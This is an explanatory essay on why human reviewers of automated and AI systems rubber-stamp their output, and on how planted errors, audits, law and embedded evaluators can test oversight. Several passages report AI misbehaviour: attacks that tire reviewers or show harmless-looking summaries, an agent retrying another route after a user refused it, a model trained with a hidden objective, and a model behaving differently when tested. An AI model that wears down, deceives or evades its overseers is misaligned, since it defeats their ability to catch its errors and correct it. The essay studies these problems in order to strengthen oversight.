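People who review a computer's suggestions often accept wrong ones that they could have caught, which psychologists call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell further, from 80% to 20%.

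A person who reviews a computer's suggestions at work may barely look at them. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that the health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims for rejection, and its doctors then signed off on the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which is too little time to study a medical file. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up routine payments.

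In Poland, a computer sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined how much help they could get, and a clerk could change the result. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) that clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 results. This rate has the same weakness as Utah's, since it does not show how many of the scores were wrong.

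AI agents have made this kind of review an everyday task for programmers. Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, lets an AI model run commands on a user's computer, and it traditionally asked the user for permission first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

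But Anthropic also tested people on commands it knew to be dangerous. The testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, the website Hyrax reported. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a separate program that screens each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline over a session. If testers late in a session also refused 3% of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests overall, then blocking 5% of dangerous ones would be only slightly better than refusing commands at random.

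Users reject 39% of the plans in which Claude describes what it intends to do, according to Hyrax. They see far fewer plans than commands, and plans are easier to read. Many of these rejections may come from users changing their minds rather than from mistakes in the plan, but they show that users are willing to refuse.

Attention would not solve the whole problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, so even a user who reads the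 whole request can't tell what it will do.

Experienced users may move from reviewing each action to interrupting the agent when they see a problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes measurements by Anthropic in which such users approved actions automatically more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. That could be sensible if they interrupt when something is going wrong, but a count of interruptions does not show whether they do. Some commands also do their damage before anyone can step in.

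### Why reviewers stop looking

The most obvious cause is a lack of time. A Utah judge on warrant duty also handles arrest warrants, protective orders, bail decisions and first court appearances, and requests arrive at night. Programmers face a similar stream of small interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention after many requests. Drawing on interviews with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

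Reviewers also relax because the system is nearly always right. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful check takes 20 seconds. A user who checks every command spends about five and a half hours for each dangerous one. If only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that time rises to more than 55 hours. As the system improves, checking therefore feels more pointless, although the remaining errors may do just as much harm.

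Approval is often less work than refusal. When a Utah judge approves an application, the system supplies a mostly completed warrant, but a judge who refuses must give a reason. The median refusal took nearly seven minutes, more than twice as long as the median approval. In theory, refusals should be faster, because a judge can refuse as soon as one requirement is missing but must check all of them before approving. De Figueiredo and colleagues take this as a sign that judges start out expecting to approve and slow down only if something looks odd. The refused applications may also have been longer or more complicated, but nobody can check this without the texts.

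Unlike the companies and groups that challenge agencies, a suspect usually does not know that police have asked for a warrant and so cannot object. Utah judges therefore see only the officer's side, and an omission in the affidavit will probably stay hidden. A programmer reviewing an AI agent's work is in a similar position to these judges unless another person or program criticizes that work.

Reviewers who never learn about their mistakes cannot correct them. Judges who spoke with the researchers mentioned no procedure for learning whether the searches they had approved found anything. A judge whose warrants usually led to searches that found nothing could go on approving similar ones for years. Cigna's doctors probably also got little feedback on the claims they wrongly rejected, since ProPublica cited an internal estimate that only 5% of patients would appeal.

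A polished presentation can make approval feel safe. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made people accept more of its wrong answers. Attackers could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. An agent might also adapt to a tired user without anyone intending it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

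Reviewers can also face blame for refusing. AlgorithmWatch reported that Polish clerks left the computer's scores unchanged partly because they feared their supervisors' reaction, lacked time and thought the process was objective. A Utah judge who turns down an officer's request to search a home may have to deal with that officer again the same week, while someone whose home is searched on weak grounds has little power over the judge. Programmers who refuse an agent's request delay their own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people who benefit from an approval have a reason not to intervene, and this applies to nearly everyone who uses an agent to finish a task.

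Refusing a request may not accomplish much. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The user could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit that the refusals were meant to set. After a few such experiences, a user may reasonably conclude that refusing is a waste of effort.

These causes usually occur together, so it is hard to say how much each one matters. Utah's judges had little time, heard no opposing party and received little feedback. Anthropic's test comes closest to isolating fatigue, because the testers' performance fell as the number of requests grew. But the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue explains only a small part of their failure.

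### How each reviewer comes to rely on the others

Organizations often respond to weak review by adding another reviewer. This helps if both reviewers stay careful. Suppose each catches 60% of the wrong conclusions that reach them. Of the 1,000 wrong conclusions in the earlier example, the first reviewer lets 400 through, and the second reduces that to 160. But if each relies on the other and catches only 30%, 490 get through, more than the 400 that one careful reviewer would miss.

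Each reviewer has an understandable reason to relax. The last reviewer knows that someone else has already removed many errors, so a careful check is less likely to find anything. The first reviewer knows that someone else will look later, so a mistake seems less serious. Each may also be unaware of how carefully the other works.

In a 1970s survey that de Figueiredo and colleagues quote, some Virginia judges gave the first half of this reasoning. They said that the police know the facts best and that a judge will examine the case if it goes to trial, so "the magistrate should generally issue the warrant." But the later check seldom leads a court to exclude evidence. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states, defendants asked courts to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. If a search finds nothing, there will usually be no trial at which to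 challenge it.

In 1984, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors can generally use evidence from an invalid warrant if the police relied on the warrant in good faith. A judge may sign a warrant expecting the trial court to correct any mistake, and the trial court may then admit the evidence because a judge signed the warrant.

It is less clear whether Utah judges relaxed when someone else had already reviewed an application. Lawyers sometimes checked an officer's application before submission. Across all applications, including refused and withdrawn ones, judges spent nearly two minutes longer on those a lawyer had checked. The researchers suspect that lawyers mostly got involved in complicated cases, which take longer anyway. Among approved warrants alone, a lawyer's check was associated with less time spent by the judge. These results neither confirm nor rule out that an earlier check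 makes judges less careful.

AI agents are also getting several layers of review. A developer trains the model to avoid dangerous commands, a classifier screens the commands it proposes, and a user can still step in. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. A tired user who stopped 5% of the missed commands would catch about six. A company could correctly say that this arrangement has "human oversight", but the human would add almost nothing to its safety.

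A later reviewer does not always make earlier ones careless. Pedersen's colleagues at EPA worked harder because they expected a court to read the details and return a bad rule to the people who had written it. A Utah judge, by contrast, may never hear that a trial court threw out evidence from a search the judge had approved. Reviewers have more reason to be careful when their mistakes come back to them than when a later reviewer corrects the mistakes without telling them.

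## Testing the reviewer and the system on cases with known answers

An organization can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by mixing conclusions it knows to be wrong with the system's real ones and counting how many of the planted errors they reject. Anthropic did something similar when it showed testers commands it knew to be dangerous.

Suppose a company plants 50 errors and the reviewer rejects 30 of them. The best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. If the reviewer caught 120 out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Exposing rubber-stamping takes far fewer cases, because a reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time.

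The company also has to include conclusions it knows are right, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 50 errors. If the reviewer refuses 3 of 50 right conclusions, the rate of false vetoes is probably between 2% and 16%. Even at the worst end of both ranges, this reviewer refuses 46% of wrong conclusions and 16% of right ones, so the review is meaningful.

With both rates, the company can also estimate how often the system is wrong, which it cannot do from the approval rate alone. If *r* is the share of all conclusions that the reviewer refuses, then *r* = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*, and therefore *w* = (*r* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*). The discerning reviewer in the earlier example refused 60% of the wrong conclusions and 5% of the right ones, or 10.5% overall. The formula gives 5.5/55, or 10% wrong, which matches the example. But the result is very sensitive to the rate of false vetoes.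 If that rate were 9% instead of 5%, the same refusals would imply that only about 3% of the conclusions were wrong. A company that wants this estimate therefore needs many more than 50 conclusions it knows to be right.

Planted errors take up the reviewer's time, and someone has to withdraw any the reviewer misses before anyone acts on them. But the company can tell the reviewer about every miss, feedback that Utah's judges seem not to get about their warrants.

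### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Airports have planted test cases for years. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and hardly ever see a bomb. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports therefore use software that adds pre-recorded images of weapons to the images of real bags. Many countries require this, to improve screeners' detection and to identify those who miss too much. But the added images sometimes look unrealistic, because they contain visual artifacts or show a weapon packed in a way nobody would pack it. A screener who learned to recognize the artifacts could score well on the added images and still miss real weapons.

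The proportion of planted errors matters too. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A test in which half the conclusions are wrong would therefore probably overstate how well a reviewer catches errors in ordinary work.

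Projected images also test only one part of airport security. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those testers had to get past the searches and the equipment as well as the person watching the screen.

Someone who plants errors in an AI system's work can easily leave clues that a real mistake wouldn't. If a tester doubles the predicted deaths in a finished ozone analysis but forgets one table, the reviewer can catch the error by noticing that the tables disagree, whereas a real mistake would affect every table. It is better to change the input and have the system redo the analysis. Real mistakes that the system made and someone later discovered are even better test cases.

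However, old mistakes can become poor tests when the system changes. Suppose training makes the system's errors more convincing, as in the earlier example, so that the reviewer catches only 20% of them and approves 93.5% of all conclusions. The reviewer will still catch 60% of the errors collected before the training. If the company keeps testing with those, it will calculate that the system is wrong 2.7% of the time and that about 1.2% of approved conclusions are wrong. The true figures would be 10% and 8.6%. The company can reduce this risk by collecting new errors after every change to the system.

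Testers could also ask a strong AI system to argue for wrong answers as convincingly as it can. That gives the reviewer a harder test, but deliberate deception may not look like an honest mistake or a habit picked up in training. The deception detector that Wen and colleagues tried failed to catch that kind of habit.

When the reviewer knows less than the system, the known answers have to come from someone who knows more than the system. Scalable oversight researchers call one version of this test "sandwiching", because the system's ability lies between the reviewer's and that of the experts who grade the result. A hospital could have junior doctors review an AI system's diagnoses, then ask specialists which ones the junior doctors should have rejected. This stops working once the system knows more than the specialists, unless the answer becomes known later, as it does for a forecast.

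### Review times, override rates and written reasons

Organizations often rely on signs that are easier to collect. Caputo suggests randomly auditing how officials respond to AI recommendations, looking for approvals that came too fast for anyone to have checked. A very short review time can rule out careful review. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, describe a 2025 proposal by the U.S. DOGE Service, a federal cost-cutting office, to have AI help rescind half of all federal regulations. It allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. At that speed, the 700,000 comments on EPA's fine-particle standard would have taken less than two hours. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful review, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is away.

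Caputo would also track how often each official overrides the system. If an official never does so, or seems to do so at random, he takes that as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight. But when the system is very good, never overriding it is weak evidence of poor oversight. If one conclusion in 1,000 is wrong, an official who reviews 200 of them has an 82% chance of seeing no errors, in which case even a perfect reviewer would override nothing. Override rates are more useful for comparing officials who handle similar cases, as with the Utah judges.

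For the most serious decisions, he would require officials to write down why they approve. This makes approving take some effort, but an official can now ask an AI system to write the reasons. An auditor could test the reasons by checking whether they would fit other cases equally well. "The evidence supports denial" would fit thousands of files, while "the March scan shows that the fracture has healed" would fit very few, and the auditor can check it against the scan.

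These signs cost little to collect for every reviewer, so an organization could use them to decide whom to test with planted errors.

### What the law demands of human reviewers

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Regulators' guidance says that an employee who routinely applies the computer's answer doesn't count as human involvement, and that the employee needs the authority and competence to change that answer.

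Courts have treated decisions as automated even when a person was formally involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that people may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court.

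Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in areas such as employment, credit and policing, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products such as toys and elevators.

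Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that have applied since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, provided people can challenge them and get a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

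An organization could test several of these demands.

| Legal demand | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Human involvement is meaningful (GDPR guidance, UK Act) | Plant wrong decisions and count how many the person changes |
| The overseer can stay aware of automation bias (AI Act) | Compare the overseer's accuracy when the system's suggestion is right and when it is wrong |
| The overseer can understand the system's limits (AI Act) | Ask the overseer to predict which cases the system will get wrong |
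| The overseer can stop the system (AI Act) | Run an unannounced drill |
| People can contest a decision (GDPR, UK Act) | Submit appeals that specialists have already judged |
| The explanation describes what was actually applied (GDPR case law) | Change the factors it names, rerun the system and see whether the result changes |
| The reviewer has authority to disagree (GDPR guidance) | Planted cases help little; look at what happened to employees who disagreed |

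None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate. The AI Act requires a design that enables someone to notice and correct errors, so a company might comply with a clear display, trained staff and a stop button even if its staff catch only one error in 20. A judge deciding whether human involvement was meaningful would learn more from how many of 50 planted errors the reviewer caught than from the reviewer's job description. But companies have a reason not to run such a test, because a bad score would be evidence against them.

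### Reviewing the system instead of each answer

Even alert staff could not check every decision when a system makes a million a year, but they could examine whether the system is fit for the job. American courts already do something like this with the computer models that agencies use to predict pollution or costs.

Ascher and Lewis explain that an agency has to describe a model's assumptions and methods, fully defend any part that someone challenges, and be aware of the model's limits. In 1994 the D.C. Circuit applied these demands to EPA, which had classified MDI, a chemical used in making foam, using a general model of how pollutants spread through the air. The court set the classification aside because EPA had not explained why the model suited a substance that is not a gas at ordinary temperatures, a gap the judges could see without knowing how to model air pollution.

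Ascher and Lewis would apply the same demands to language models. An agency that used one to write a rule would have to explain why it chose that model, what instructions it gave, how it checked the results and why it trusts them. In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude would have courts look harder at an agency that uses AI to draft rules, to make choices of value that Congress left open, or to set policies that affect people's rights or safety than at one that uses it to find facts or summarize documents. They would sometimes have courts reject the use of AI altogether, partly because they think it cannot weigh evidence and give reasons. That belief is hard to maintain now that AI agents have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. But their worry about values doesn't depend on it, because better reasoning would not give an AI system the authority to make choices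 of value. One of their examples is a policy on where to house pregnant teenage migrants who arrive without their parents.

### Caputo's dossier and the price of an audit

Caputo turns these demands into a general scheme for government in his 2026 article. Federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". For any system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases, he would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record. For an AI system that recommends whether to grant disability benefits, the dossier would cover:

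- what the system decides, and whether the people who review its recommendations ever use their discretion
- where its training data came from and what is missing from them
- how often it is wrong, measured separately for different groups of claimants
- how testers tried to make it fail, and what the agency did about the weaknesses they found
- how the agency will notice if its accuracy declines
- what explanations it can give, and how far to trust them
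- every change to the system, who is responsible for it, and what its supplier keeps secret

The agency would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the likely effects whenever a change to the system was "material". A new version that approved noticeably fewer claims would count. So might one that approved the same number but relied on medical evidence instead of work history, because claimants would need to send in different documents. Other triggers are a loss of accuracy for one group and a switch to a different model design. Caputo compares this to the existing requirement that an agency invite new comments if its final rule differs too much from its proposal. Minor updates would go only into the change log, since following the full procedure for each one would leave the agency unable to update the system.

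An agency that kept up its dossier, tested and monitored its system, and had independent auditors confirm this would earn what Caputo calls "deference to audit". Courts would presume that the technical parts of its decisions were reasonable. An agency that had not let anyone check its system could not earn this deference by claiming expertise. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not by saying that AI in general is untrustworthy.

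Much then depends on the auditors. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central office for the most consequential systems. He admits that the outside bodies would need more technical staff. A court that only confirms that an audit took place could accept the auditors' conclusions without checking them, just as a tired user can accept a classifier's output.

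Planted flaws can also test auditors. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what it was. Three teams found the objective. The fourth failed, but it could only question the model and had no access to its internals or training data. One team with restricted access is very little evidence, but the result suggests that an audit that finds no problems is more reliable when the auditors had that access.

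Caputo says his plan succeeds only if the work of overseeing AI grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If audit costs rise in proportion to complexity, he writes, the dossier is "another sediment layer" on top of the paperwork administrative law has long accumulated, and his proposal fails. He expects costs to grow more slowly because checking is usually cheaper than producing, and because auditors can reuse a test across many systems and cases. An audit that costs $1 million adds $100 to each decision if the system makes 10,000 of them, but only $1 if it makes a million. That saving comes from the number of decisions, however, and doesn't show how costs change with complexity. If the next model is ten times as complex, a $2 million audit would meet Caputo's test, but a $10 million audit would mean that costs had risen in proportion to complexity.

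### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun letting outside auditors work on their premises. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst failures can happen while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

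On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

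METR's first report under this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but cannot examine it.

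By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), even though the older terms let it block publication entirely. But those reviewers had seen only the company's own report. Evaluators who see more secrets will probably have more to leave out, so the number of removals is a poor measure of how open a company is.

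OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask them to remove other confidential information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the uncensored version. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment for the work.

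Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the project's terms. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

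A critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought these conversations mattered because they show evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

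Apollo's project will take 24 person-months at one company. That gives some idea of how much work a serious audit takes now, but not of how much more it will take in the future. Four months is also long enough for a company to replace the model being examined, and a new examination would then be needed under Caputo's trigger.

### Good scores that may not carry over

Tests with known answers can mislead when the questions that matter don't have them. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a small Claude model reviewed a larger one's answers well on difficult science questions but did no better than chance on a harder set. A company that had tested this reviewer only on the first set would have trusted it on the second.

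A company can look for this decline by testing the reviewer at several levels of difficulty. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 70% to 60% as the questions get harder, the company has no reason to expect it to stay at 60% on even harder questions. The company can also look back at predictions that nobody could check at the time and see whether the reviewer rejected the ones that turned out to be wrong. But some conclusions may stay uncheckable for decades, and a reviewer's good record in chemistry is weak evidence that they can judge claims about the long-term effects of a new policy.

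The answers used for testing can also be wrong. An agency might report that its benefits system agrees with human examiners on 95% of past claims. If the examiners were too strict with one illness, the system will score higher by repeating their mistake than by correcting it.

The 2015 Volkswagen scandal showed that a product can pass tests without being safe. Software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them, but let the cars emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI system may come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. An AI reviewer could have the same fault and check planted conclusions more carefully than real ones.

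Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by studying what a system did when nobody was testing it. Apollo will look for attempts to undermine control during OpenAI's internal use, and METR plans to examine the company's largest training run. This kind of evidence is harder to fake, but ruling out rare events takes a lot of it. If evaluators examine 300 real actions chosen at random and find no misconduct, the true rate is probably below 1%, provided they can recognize misconduct. A system that takes a million actions could still misbehave thousands of times.
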